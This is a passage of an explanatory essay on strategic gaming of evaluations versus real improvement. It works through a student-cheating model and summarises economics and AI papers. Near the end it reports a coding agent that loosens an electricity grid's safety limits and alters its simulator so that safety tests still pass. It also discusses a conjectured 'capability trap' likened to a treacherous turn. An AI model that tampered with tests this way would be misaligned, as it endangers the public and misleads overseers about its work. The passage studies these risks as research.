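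If marks are proportional to units, the student still switches at the limit, so the extra measure delays the switch but doesn't make it more gradual. Poorly chosen weights make the switch happen earlier again. For example, if the test counts for three quarters of the grade, the student starts cheating on it at about *a* = 5.3.

The limit of 4*n* assumes that studying helps equally with everything. If an hour of studying does only a quarter as much for the homework as for the test, the two ratios are 4/*a* and 1/*a*, and the limit is 5.

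It also assumes that each measure needs its own trick. Suppose the student finds a way into the school's records and can change both marks with the effort that one used to take. His choice then depends only on the ratio 4/*a*, and the limit returns to 4 however many measures there are. A student with an ability of 6 who found such a trick would switch from only studying to only cheating, though his ability hadn't changed. The number of measures therefore matters less than the number of tricks needed to cover them. If two tricks together cover five measures, and neither covers all five, the limit is 8, not 20.

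Extra measures can even do harm when one way of gaming raises several measures and each kind of improvement raises only one. One of Kleinberg and Raghavan's proofs uses a case with two worthwhile activities, each of which adds 3 units an hour to its own measure, and one undesirable activity that adds 2 units an hour to both. The evaluator can get people to do either worthwhile activity by counting only its measure, but she cannot get them to do both, because an hour split evenly between the two adds 1.5 units to each measure and the undesirable activity adds as much in 45 minutes. With the costs of the running example, a teacher whose students have one trick that works in two separate subjects could get them to study both only up to *a* = 2. Between 2 and 4, she could get them to study only one.

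### Improvement that lasts

Suppose the student takes a similar exam every term, with the same reward per point. A fraction of what he learns survives from one term to the next, and he values next term's reward at a fraction of this term's. Write *d* for the product of the two fractions. A point learned now is then worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*), while a copied point is worth 1. For each point's worth of reward, improvement costs only

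(1 − *d*) × 4/*a*

If the student retains 90 per cent of what he knows and values next term's reward at five sixths of this term's, *d* is 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75, and a learned point is worth four copied ones. The effective unit cost of improvement then falls from 4/*a* to 1/*a*, so it equals the cost of gaming, 16/*a*², at *a* = 16 instead of *a* = 4.

| *d* | Copied points that one learned point is worth | Crossing point |
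|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 |

The last two rows show how much a small error in *d* matters when knowledge lasts and the student is patient. An examiner who estimates *d* at 0.95 when it is really 0.9 will expect the crossing at twice the ability level where it occurs.

Durability and several measures multiply each other. With two separately gamed measures and *d* = 0.75, the limit is 32.

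The crossing also depends on how often exams take place. If a learned point loses half its value over a year, *d* is 0.5 with yearly exams and the crossing is at 8. With quarterly exams, *d* is about 0.84 and the crossing is at about 25, because what the student learns counts in four times as many exams, while he has to cheat afresh in each. This assumes that every exam carries the same reward and takes the same effort to cheat in. For a coding agent that starts each task with no memory of the last, *d* is zero, because careful work on one program doesn't raise its score on the next.

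The benefits of gaming can also last, as when a forged certificate stays on a student's record for years. If the certificate's value fades as slowly as that of real learning, the two effects cancel and the crossing returns to 4. If gaming has a *d* of 0.9 and improvement has a *d* of 0.75, gaming costs 1.6/*a*² and improvement costs 1/*a*, so the crossing falls to 1.6.

Ability may also affect *d*. Suppose abler students remember more, so that 1 − *d* falls as 1/*a*. The cost of improvement is then 4/*a*², the relative cost of gaming stays at 4, and the crossing disappears. Anyone who assumes that ability lowers the cost of gaming faster than the cost of improvement should therefore check whether ability also makes improvement last longer.

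With separate squared costs, durability shifts the gradual mix in the same way. When *d* is 0.75, gaming accounts for *a*/(*a* + 16) of the new points in each exam instead of *a*/(*a* + 4). This share is 20 per cent at *a* = 4 and reaches 50 per cent at *a* = 16.

### When the exams come to an end

The sum 1 + *d* + *d*² + … assumes there is always another exam. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom model to a fixed number of rounds. The student has the same budget in each round and wants the highest total grade. Some fraction of his studying carries over to every later round, but his cheating does not.

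Harris and colleagues use conversion rates of 1 for studying and 3 for cheating. In a single round, the two ratios sum to only 2/3, so no rule can make the student study. With three or more rounds and full carry-over, equal weights are enough. A unit of effort spent cheating then adds 1.5 to the grade once, while a unit spent studying adds 1 in the current round and 1 in each later round. Over three rounds, studying twice and then cheating earns 1 + 2 + 3.5 = 6.5, compared with 6 for studying throughout and 4.5 for cheating throughout.

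The best plan ends with cheating because nothing the student learns in the last round can raise a later mark. Harris and colleagues prove that when marks are proportional to effort, the student can treat each round as a separate problem and do no worse by putting the whole budget into one activity. The last round is then the same as Kleinberg and Raghavan's original problem. If κ is below 1 in that round, the student cheats, however long the course has been.

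They also derive how many rounds must remain for the teacher to be able to induce studying. With a single measure, the number of later rounds must be at least

(cheating rate − studying rate) ÷ (studying rate × fraction carried over)

For rates of 1 and 3 with full carry-over, this is 2. As long as some knowledge carries over and cheating does not, a long enough course always exists. If cheating carries over too, studying has to accumulate faster. The paper's formula for several measures is too generous because it lets the teacher count a different measure against each kind of cheating, when she has to choose one set of weights. For the one-round classroom, the formula implies that studying is possible where the paper shows it is not.

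Harris and colleagues do not vary ability. In the running example with one measure, a unit of effort spent cheating earns *a*/4 times as many points as one spent studying. With full carry-over, the student therefore studies while at least *a*/4 − 1 exams remain after the current one. For a course of ten exams, this gives the following pattern, assuming the student studies when the two options tie.

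| Ability *a* | Exams he studies for | Exams he cheats in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | all 10 | none |
| 8 | first 9 | last 1 |
| 16 | first 7 | last 3 |
| 24 | first 5 | last 5 |
| 40 | first 1 | last 9 |
| 44 | none | all 10 |

The student switches completely in every exam, but at an ability of 4 in the last exam, 8 in the one before and 40 in the first. An examiner who looked only at totals for the whole course would see cheating rise with ability in small steps and might conclude that costs were curved. She could correct this mistake by checking when the cheating happened, since under linear costs each student cheats only at the end of the course.

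The claim that some course is always long enough depends on assuming that knowledge that survives to the next round never fades afterwards, and that the student values all rounds equally. With *d* = 0.75, a learned point is worth only four copied ones even in an endless course, so no course is long enough when *a* is above 16. Harris and colleagues name discounting past effort as a possible extension.

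In an appendix, they replace the fixed budget with a quadratic cost of effort. Most of their findings still hold, but the student no longer puts all their effort into one activity in each round.

### Promotion and relegation

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* includes both fading and discounting. Its agents face an endless series of tests at successive levels, with a higher reward at each level. The paper proves that if gaming costs less than (1 − *d*) times as much as improvement, an agent never improves, wherever the designer sets the standards. In the experiment described earlier, agents retained 90 per cent of their attainment and valued the next period at 80 per cent, so *d* was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Improvement disappeared once gaming cost less than 0.28, which is 1 − *d*.

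Above that limit improvement becomes possible, but a badly chosen standard can still lead to gaming. The saving from durable improvement is worth having only to someone who will want the same points next time. If a standard is so high that keeping up with it costs more than the reward, an agent close to it will cheat to collect the reward while he can, and one further away will do nothing. Leaving aside any benefit that promotion itself brings, the highest standard that a perfectly patient agent would keep up honestly is

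reward per test ÷ (fraction lost between tests × unit cost of improvement)

Suppose passing is worth 1 each term and the student forgets a tenth of what he knows between exams. In the running example, the highest standard he is willing to keep up is 10 points at *a* = 4 and 20 points at *a* = 8. Greater ability therefore raises this limit while also making cheating easier.

For standards somewhat below the limit, the paper finds that agents just short of the standard improve, those further below it cheat, and those furthest below it do nothing. This is the opposite of the pattern in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, where costs are per attempt. In this paper costs are per point, so the extra cost of improving rather than cheating grows with the size of the gap.

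A standard can also be too low. The model includes a "leg-up", an automatic gain in true attainment for agents at higher levels, as when a good mark brings a student more of the teacher's attention. If the leg-up is larger than what an agent at the standard forgets, he can win promotion by gaming and then rise past the standard through the leg-up, so gaming also has a lasting benefit. When there are only two levels, the paper finds agents combining gaming and improvement in the same period only in this case.

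The designer can avoid both problems by setting each standard where forgetting and the leg-up balance. If students lose a tenth of their attainment each term and gain one point for every level above the first, the standards are 10, 20, 30 and so on. The paper proves that such a ladder can lead agents to any level by improvement alone if the reward for each level is large enough and gaming costs enough relative to improvement. With *d* = 0.75, gaming must cost at least 0.34 times as much as improvement, which is stricter than the 0.25 needed for improvement to be possible at all. In the running example, these thresholds guarantee an honest ladder up to about *a* = 11.6 and rule one out above *a* = 16. The theorems do not determine whether one exists between those values.

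The simulations take their starting attainments from credit score data and search for the reward, number of levels and standards that serve the designer best. With *d* = 0.64, improvement is impossible if gaming costs less than 0.36 times as much as improvement.

| Cost of improvement | Cost of gaming | Ratio | Levels chosen | What an agent starting at the bottom does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 6 | Improves to the top |
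| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 7 | Improves to the top |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 2 | Improves to the top |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 8 | Never improves, and stalls at level 5 |

Gaming has the lower unit cost in all four rows, so someone comparing costs for a single exam would predict gaming every time. That prediction is right only in the last row.

In another simulation, the agent games even though improvement is possible in principle. The cost of gaming is above the (1 − *d*) limit but below what the honest ladder requires. The agent cheats his way to the top level within four periods, then repeatedly drops a level and cheats his way back. After nine periods, the leg-up has raised his attainment enough that one honest effort keeps him at the top. His final position alone does not reveal that he cheated earlier.

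These designs depend on the designer knowing how long improvement lasts. In the first case in the table, agents retain 80 per cent of their attainment. If the designer overestimates this figure by 10 per cent, she sets standards that the agents will not keep up honestly. They end up relying entirely on gaming, and she loses 82 per cent of the value of the design. She loses less than one per cent if she underestimates retention by the same proportion.

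### Agents who do not look ahead

Durability affects an agent's choice only if he cares about later evaluations. For a student who considers only the next exam, *d* is zero. A student with an ability of 10 will study if *d* is 0.75 but cheat if it is 0.5, even if his costs and memory are the same and *d* is lower only because he is less patient.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) analyses short-sighted agents of this kind on a similar ladder without the leg-up, where test results are partly random. Such an agent always games if gaming has the lower unit cost. The paper therefore compares two agents with fixed habits, one who never games and one who never improves, to see which does better in the long run.

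On a ladder with suitably small steps, an honest agent, who never games, spends most of his time near the top. The true attainment of an agent who never improves decays to zero, and he stays around the highest level he can reach from zero by gaming. The honest agent also earns more after costs if the steps are small enough. The proof of this result fails when gaming costs far less than improvement or when the reward per level is very large. In the simulations, both agents reached higher levels when the reward was larger, but the honest agent's advantage narrowed.

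The main simulation sets the unit costs at 0.80 for improvement and 0.75 for gaming, a gaming-to-improvement ratio of 0.94. In the running example, a student reaches that ratio at about *a* = 4.3, just past the ordinary crossing. The honest agent's success in the simulation is therefore only weak evidence about what happens when gaming costs much less than improvement.

Huang and colleagues also simulate an agent who chooses at random in each period between the best improving action and the best gaming action. When he improves less than about 10 per cent of the time, the evaluator does worse than if he never improved, because his occasional real gains let him reach more levels and game those too. When he improves more than about 40 per cent of the time, he spends most periods at the top level.

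Finally, they use reinforcement learning to approximate the best policy for an agent who looks ahead and can game, improve or do both. Even when improving has the higher cost, an agent following this policy can put more effort into improving than into gaming, especially when the steps between levels are small. They do not prove when this happens, and they describe the behaviour of a farsighted agent on their ladder as an open question.

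## Step four: work out what happens to true quality

A student who gets a growing share of his points by cheating may still be learning more than before. His gain in true quality is his total score gain multiplied by the fraction he earned honestly. If his score gain doubles while that fraction falls from a half to a third, he learns a third more.

Two examples from step three show that the gaming share alone doesn't determine how much a student studies. Both have separate squared costs and a gaming share of *a*/(*a* + 4). In one, every point is worth 4 to the student, who earns *a* points by studying. In the other, he needs exactly ten points to win a prize large enough to justify the effort, so he earns 40/(*a* + 4) of them by studying.

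| Ability *a* | Gaming share, both cases | Quality gained, every point pays | Quality gained, ten points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 67% | 8 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 80% | 16 | 2 |

When he needs exactly ten points, each extra copied point replaces an honest one, but when every point is rewarded, copying more doesn't reduce his studying. An intermediate case is one where each further point is worth less than the last. If the next point is worth 16/(1 + *x*) to a student who has already gained *x*, he learns 2 points' worth at *a* = 2 and 3.5 at *a* = 16, and never more than 4 however able he becomes.

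### Separate costs, shared costs and a fixed hour

With separate costs and a constant reward, improvement keeps rising because the student keeps working harder. His total cost of effort rises 64-fold, from 2.5 at *a* = 1 to 160 at *a* = 16. That may be realistic for a company that can hire more staff as its returns grow, but it is hardly realistic for a student, whose time is limited.

Perfect substitutes give the opposite result. In step two's example, the cost is half the square of total hours and each point is worth 1. The student gains *a*²/16 points by studying while *a* is below 4, so the quality he gains climbs to 1, then drops to zero when he switches to copying at *a* = 4. His score keeps rising and reaches 16 at *a* = 8, but all of it comes from copying. He keeps whatever he knew before, but his effort no longer adds to it.

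A fixed amount of time lies between these cases. Suppose the student has one hour, of which he spends h_I studying and h_G cheating. The first minutes of each activity are the most productive, so a quarter of an hour yields half as many points as a full hour:

score = √h_I/c_I + √h_G/c_G, with h_I + h_G = 1

Here c_I and c_G are the unit costs of the running example, 4/*a* and 16/*a*², so a full hour of studying yields *a*/4 points and a full hour of cheating yields *a*²/16. He divides the hour so that another minute would add the same to his score either way. That happens when h_I/h_G = (c_G/c_I)², which is 16/*a*². He therefore studies for 16/(*a*² + 16) of the hour, and the quality he gains is

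√h_I/c_I = *a*/√(*a*² + 16)

| Ability *a* | Minutes spent studying | Gaming share | Quality gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 20% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 12 | 80% | 0.89 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 94% | 0.97 |

The student with an ability of 16 learns more in three and a half minutes than the student with an ability of 4 learns in half an hour. Quality never falls as ability rises, but it can't exceed 1, and above *a* = 8, almost all the growth in the score comes from cheating.

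### When quality falls

If the cost of gaming falls faster, as 64/*a*³, the unit costs still cross at *a* = 4, but the quality gained is 0.49, 0.71, 0.49 and 0.25 at abilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16. The student's score still rises, from 1.4 at an ability of 4 to 8.2 at 8 and 64 at 16.

To see why, write the quality gained in terms of the two costs:

quality = c_G/(c_I√(c_I² + c_G²))

At high ability c_G is much smaller than c_I, so the square root is nearly c_I and quality is nearly c_G/c_I². For each one per cent rise in ability, the numerator falls by *t* per cent and the denominator by 2*s* per cent, where *t* and *s* are the ability elasticities of gaming and improvement. Quality therefore eventually falls if *t* is more than twice *s*, and levels off if *t* is exactly twice *s*, as in the running example.

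The table sets *s* = 1 and varies *t*, with the crossing at *a* = 4 in every row.

| Gaming elasticity *t* | *a* = 2 | *a* = 4 | *a* = 8 | *a* = 16 | *a* = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.79 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

At *a* = 4, all four students earn half their points by cheating, and they all cheat more as their ability rises. An examiner who tested only abilities of 2 and 4 would find quality rising in every row, though slightly less in the rows where it later collapses. She could get some warning from the gaming share, because quality peaks when the share reaches *s*/(*t* − *s*), which is 67 per cent for *t* = 2.5 and 50 per cent for *t* = 3. However, she needs to know the elasticities to calculate this threshold.

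The condition does not depend on how she measures ability. Squaring the ability scale halves both elasticities, so their ratio stays the same, as explained in step one.

The factor of two depends on curvature. It arises because the time needed grows with the square of the points. If time grows with the power *p* of the points instead, the same reasoning gives a factor of *p*. With *p* = 3, quality eventually falls only if gaming's elasticity is more than three times that of improvement. With *p* = 1.1, it eventually falls if gaming's elasticity is more than 10 per cent higher, and as *p* approaches 1, any excess is enough. The fixed-hour case then approaches that of perfect substitutes, where quality collapses whenever the costs cross.

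These rules are calculated from the running example and assume that the student always has one hour. If he has two hours, he gains 1.41 times as many points from each activity, and the gaming share does not change.

### An evaluator who changes the reward

A low gaming share can also be a bad sign. An evaluator who expects gaming may cut the reward, which discourages real effort too.

Suppose an employer pays a worker a constant rate per point of measured performance and values each point of real improvement at 8. The worker's cost of improving is ½(4/*a*)*i*². The table compares a curved cost of gaming, ½(16/*a*²)*g*², with a flat cost of 16/*a*² per point. In each case the employer chooses the rate that leaves her best off.

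| Ability *a* | Curved: rate | Curved: quality | Curved: gaming share | Flat: rate | Flat: quality | Flat: gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 33% | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 8 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 67% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0% |

With the flat cost, the employer never sets a rate above 16/*a*², because a higher one would lead the worker to game without limit. The worker therefore never games, assuming he is honest when gaming gains him nothing, but above *a* = 2 his real output shrinks as his ability rises. With the curved cost, the employer accepts some gaming because paying for it also gets her more real work. At *a* = 8 she gets more than five times as much real improvement as with the flat cost, so comparing only the gaming shares would make the better arrangement look worse.

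The same distinction appears in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021), which covers workers who can misreport results after the event. The best contract always prevents manipulation when the cost of manipulating is linear, but sometimes allows it when that cost is convex, provided that effort is productive enough to be worth rewarding and the losses stay small. According to the paper, "productive enough" is hard to define mathematically.

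Cutting the reward also requires some freedom from competition. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, model workers who try to impress future employers, partly through unproductive effort. They argue that markets cannot commit to weaker incentives, even when those would be better. Firms may be able to weaken incentives by obscuring each worker's contribution, which gives workers less reason to show off.

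With a fixed hour, a lower rate has no effect, because the worker spends the whole hour on whatever mix gains the most points, whether a point is worth 4 or 0.04. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for a worker's attention, the best contract may pay a fixed wage regardless of measured performance. That removes the reason to game, but it works only if the worker has some other reason to do the job well.

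### More effort at unchanged costs

All the quality results so far come from ability lowering the two costs at different rates. An agent can also start to game because it has more effort to spend. Let ability be a budget *B*, which the agent divides between improvement effort x_I and gaming effort x_G to maximise

2√x_I + 0.5x_G

Each unit of gaming adds half a point, however much the agent does. Each further unit of improvement effort adds less than the one before. The next unit adds 1/√x_I points, which falls to 0.5 when x_I = 4. An agent with a budget below 4 therefore only improves, and an agent with a larger budget puts 4 units into improvement and the rest into gaming.

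| Budget *B* | Improvement effort | Gaming effort | Quality gained | Score gain | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 60% |
| 36 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 20 | 80% |

Gaming begins at a threshold and grows from zero, even though the relative difficulty of the two activities has not changed. Quality stops rising at the threshold but does not fall.

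As in step one, the mix changes because returns diminish faster for one activity than for the other. (Kleinberg and Raghavan's finding that a larger budget never puts an agent beyond the reach of every rule still holds here, because it concerns what an evaluator could achieve by rewriting the rule.)

### A conjectured capability trap

Wang and Huang's March 2026 preprint treats capability as a budget of this kind. It contains a theorem about effort under a fixed evaluation and two conjectures about agents that weaken the evaluation.

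The theorem concerns an agent whose work has many qualities, only some of which the evaluation measures. The agent gives part of its weight to the evaluation and the rest to what its principal, the person or company it works for, wants. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. Their "distortion index" compares the weight the agent gives a quality with the weight the principal would give it. If the agent gives 80 per cent of its weight to the evaluation, the index for every unmeasured quality is 0.2.

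An agent can put too little effort into an unmeasured quality and still put more into it as its capability grows. Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only one, at its true importance. With the 80 per cent weight, the agent spends about 4 per cent of its budget on the unmeasured quality, where the principal would want 50 per cent. She gets 83 per cent of the total quality the budget could have produced. The split of effort and the 83 per cent figure are the same at every budget, so quadrupling the budget doubles both qualities.

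Wang and Huang also argue that the neglected part grows when an agent gets more tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs and a hundred tools in 4,950, and they expect evaluators' budgets to grow too slowly to test all of them. The index for each unmeasured quality would still be 0.2, but it would apply to a larger share of what matters. They concede that the problem is milder when qualities improve together, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence.

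Wang and Huang's first conjecture is the manipulation threshold described earlier, which they write as *B*\*. Above it, the agent's manipulation makes the evaluation cover fewer qualities. They call the range below *B*\* the Goodhart regime and the range above it the Campbell regime, after two scholars who described how measures fail when people act on them.

Their second conjecture is that the principal's welfare may fall over some range above *B*\*, which they call a capability trap. She loses because the agent diverts effort from production and also neglects qualities that have dropped out of the evaluation. With the 80 per cent weight, a quality that the evaluation had measured correctly would fall from an index of 1 to 0.2.

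Wang and Huang present this as an economic version of the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that an AI system might cooperate while it is weak and defect once it is strong. Their agent has the same objective throughout and only its budget changes, so it needs no plan to wait until it is strong.

### What the argument for a threshold establishes

Wang and Huang's reasoning about diminishing returns implies that the cost of a first small amount of manipulation exceeds its benefit at a low budget and falls below it at a high one. If benefit minus cost changes continuously with the budget, it must equal zero at some budget in between, by the intermediate value theorem.

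That gives at least one crossing, but there could be three. In the budget example, suppose evaluators watch agents with budgets between 9 and 16 closely enough to cut the return on gaming from 0.5 to 0.2, but cannot do the same for agents with larger budgets. Agents then start to game at 4, stop at around 9 and start again at around 16. A single threshold requires the net benefit of manipulation to change sign only once, as it would if it always rose with capability. Wang and Huang have not verified this monotonicity condition.

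A crossing can also occur without a jump, because a jump requires a tie between two separate plans, as step two showed. The budget example has exactly one threshold but no such tie, so gaming grows gradually from zero.

Increasing returns to gaming can make two different plans score the same. Suppose gaming effort yields x_G²/16 points, perhaps because the agent must understand much of the grading system before it can exploit any of it, while improvement still yields 2√x_I. At a budget of 9, the agent can put everything into improvement and score 6, or put 1 unit into improvement and 8 into gaming and score 2 + 4 = 6. The first plan is better just below that budget, and the second is better just above it. At the switch, the quality gained falls from 6 to 2 and gaming's share of the score jumps from zero to 67 per cent. The score itself does not jump, but it starts to rise three times as fast.

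In this example, the first small amount of gaming yields almost nothing at any budget, so checking only whether the first unit is worthwhile would never predict gaming. Wang and Huang define *B*\* as the point where the marginal benefit of manipulation equals its marginal cost. That condition gives the threshold when manipulation starts gradually, but finding a sharp switch requires comparing whole plans. In this example, a mixed plan with equal marginal returns exists from a budget of about 7.6, well below the budget at which it becomes the better choice.

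A fixed cost of learning how to manipulate could also make the transition sharp, as could an evaluation that loses qualities one at a time. If hiding one quality from the evaluator takes 5 units of effort and 4 units achieve nothing, the agent will spend either 5 or none. Wang and Huang do not specify how effort spent on manipulation reduces coverage, so their model allows either a sharp or a gradual transition.

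They require a "sufficiently sharp" transition for welfare to fall, but it can also fall when gaming starts gradually. Suppose gaming yields *B*/8 points per unit of effort, so agents with larger budgets are better at it, and improvement still yields 2√x_I. Gaming effort again rises from zero once the budget passes 4. Above that budget, improvement effort is 64/*B*² and the quality gained is 16/*B*, so both fall as *B* rises.

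| Budget *B* | Quality gained | Gaming share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 32% |
| 8 | 2 | 78% |
| 16 | 1 | 97% |

Quality starts to fall as soon as gaming begins, because the agent spends all of its extra budget on gaming and also takes effort away from improvement. When the return on gaming stayed at 0.5, the agent spent exactly the extra budget on gaming, and quality stayed flat. So the second conjecture does not need a jump. It depends mainly on manipulation becoming more rewarding as capability grows, which Wang and Huang assume.

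### Other models in which quality rises and then falls

Two other papers prove similar results without a manipulation threshold. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI system that gradually changes the world to raise a score. The score leaves out some of the things the designer cares about, all of which draw on the same limited resources. In the paper's example, a content recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is the sum of the four, but the score counts only the first two. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100.

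For instance, the system might start with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, which the score counts, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being are zero, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and utility falls to 14.1. Over the whole shift, the score rises from 2 to 14.1.

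Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the score ends at its minimum. They also show that optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes utility below any given level if the missing attributes can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot make up for an unlimited loss in one attribute.

Their system neglects things rather than gaming in the strict sense, and time spent optimising grows rather than ability. The damage can also be worse than in the running example, because the system uses up existing well-being and diversity, while the student can at worst learn nothing.

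Gaming that destroys quality can cancel the gain from learning even in the most favourable case. With separate costs and every point worth 4, the student learned *a* points' worth and copied *a*²/4 points. If each copied point also did 0.1 points' worth of damage, the net gain would be *a* − 0.025*a*². It would peak at 10 when *a* = 20 and fall back to zero at *a* = 40.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that could do such damage. The agent manages an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its score improves, but the risk of a serious blackout grows. An incompetent agent would be safer because it could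 hardly get a code change accepted.

One model represents limited capability as weak "optimisation pressure". The agent starts out equally likely to choose any plan in a set, and pressure shifts it towards plans with higher scores. The probability of a plan is proportional to *e* raised to the power of pressure times score. Suppose there are 1,000 plans: 900 do nothing, 99 raise both the score and true quality by 1, and one exploit raises the score by 2 but lowers true quality by 1. Average quality then changes smoothly as pressure increases. It is 0.10 with no pressure, 0.48 at a pressure of 3 and −0.19 at a pressure of 5, and it approaches −1 as the agent becomes certain to choose the exploit.

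Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a score carries about what the designer wants, there is a score with that little information that beats the baseline at some positive level of pressure. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only that the plans that looked equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. They also prove that an agent that fully maximises its score falls below a safety threshold, which is no higher than the baseline, unless the score carries a very large amount of information. This second theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, although they extend it to groups of similar outcomes.

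Together the theorems show that more capability can lower true quality, as Wang and Huang conjecture. The theorems compare a limited agent with an unlimited one, so they don't establish how many times quality rises and falls between the two, or how suddenly it changes.

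## From one agent to a population

An examiner usually sees many students, each at one level of ability, rather than one student at every level. The students also differ in other ways, such as whether they have a friend who sells answers or are too nervous to use them. If the cost of cheating varies between students of equal ability, the examiner can learn little from a smooth curve for the whole class about what any one student does.

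Suppose costs are linear, so that each student switches completely from studying to cheating at his own crossing point. Studying costs everyone 4/*a* per point, but the constant in the cost of cheating, 16 in the running example, now varies. A student whose constant is 8 switches at *a* = 2, and one whose constant is 32 switches at *a* = 8. Let the logarithm of the constant follow a bell curve centred on ln 16 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so that about two thirds of students have constants between 8 and 32. A student cheats if his constant is below 4*a*, so the fraction of students who cheat is

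Φ(ln(*a*/4)/0.7)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table shows a different class, in which all the students are identical and each mixes the two activities, with a curvature of 1.42.

| Ability *a* | Students who cheat, if each one switches | Gaming share of every student, if all mix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 84% | 84% |
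| 16 | 98% | 96% |

The two averages never differ by much more than one percentage point. An examiner who concluded from the smooth average that individual students mix gaming and improving would be wrong about every student in the first class. A larger sample of averages would hardly help her.

The spread of the switches depends on the elasticities as well as on the variation in costs. In the running example, the middle two thirds of students switch between *a* = 2 and *a* = 8. If the gaming elasticity were 1.5 instead of 2, with the same variation in costs, they would switch between about *a* = 4 and *a* = 65.

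The switch is gradual only if students differ in the cost of cheating relative to studying. If the cost of studying varies as much as the cost of cheating, and independently of it, 24 per cent of students cheat at *a* = 2, compared with 16 per cent when only the cost of cheating varies. But if the two costs rise and fall in proportion from student to student, everyone switches at *a* = 4, however much their costs differ.

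### Natural scores and gaming ability

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) models agents who differ in two traits. One of its examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text and metadata. A site's "natural action", η, is what the search engine would see if the owner didn't try to influence the ranking. The owner's "gaming ability", γ, reflects the skill or resources he has for making the site appear more relevant.

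The search engine observes *x* and gives the site a ranking score of *βx* plus a constant, so *β* is the sensitivity of the rule. Raising *x* above η costs the owner

(*x* − η)²/(2*m*γ)

where *m* measures how easy the data are to manipulate for everyone. The next unit of manipulation earns him *β* and costs (*x* − η)/(*m*γ). Setting these equal gives

*x* = η + *mβ*γ

The agent therefore manipulates in proportion to his gaming ability and the sensitivity of the rule, with no threshold, as with the squared costs in step two. With *m* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, a site with a natural action of 5 and a gaming ability of 3 shows 6.5. It outranks a better site with a natural action of 6 and a gaming ability of 0.5, which shows 6.25.

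The damage depends on the correlation between the two traits. Suppose both have a variance of 1, with *m* = 1 and *β* = 1. If the traits are uncorrelated, the observed data explain half of the variation in natural actions. With a correlation of 0.5, they explain three quarters, because the owners who manipulate most also tend to have the best sites, so gaming mostly widens the gaps between sites without changing their order. With a correlation of −0.5, they explain only a quarter. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in college admissions, where well-off students tend to have both better schooling and more help with test preparation. They think a negative correlation is plausible among online sellers, since a seller who buys fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

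If an examiner used natural scores to measure ability, her findings would depend on the same correlation. Suppose the average gaming ability is 2 and *β* is 0.5, so that the class as a whole manipulates by 1 point on average. Students one standard deviation above the average natural score then manipulate by an average of 1.25 points if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.75 if it is −0.5. Gaming appears to rise with ability in the first case and fall in the second, although the cost of manipulation has the same form in both.

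Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the designer should make the rule less sensitive than the data seem to justify. In their example, where the traits are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, a designer who ignores manipulation sets *β* = 1. If she keeps re-estimating the rule from the data it produces, she settles at *β* = 0.68, but the best rule she could commit to has *β* = 0.59. By their formula, the average squared errors of these three rules are 1, 0.32 and 0.29. The first rule does no better than ignoring the data, which also gives an error of 1.

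We cannot use the model to distinguish a switch from a mix, because its agents cannot improve. Frankel and Kartik describe manipulation as pure gaming that produces nothing the designer wants. Every point an agent gains is therefore gamed, and his gaming share is 100 per cent at every ability. If we add improvement with its own squared cost, gaming and improvement are both proportional to *β*. Lowering *β* from 0.68 to 0.59 then cuts both by about 13 per cent and leaves the gaming share unchanged.

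### Competition for a prize

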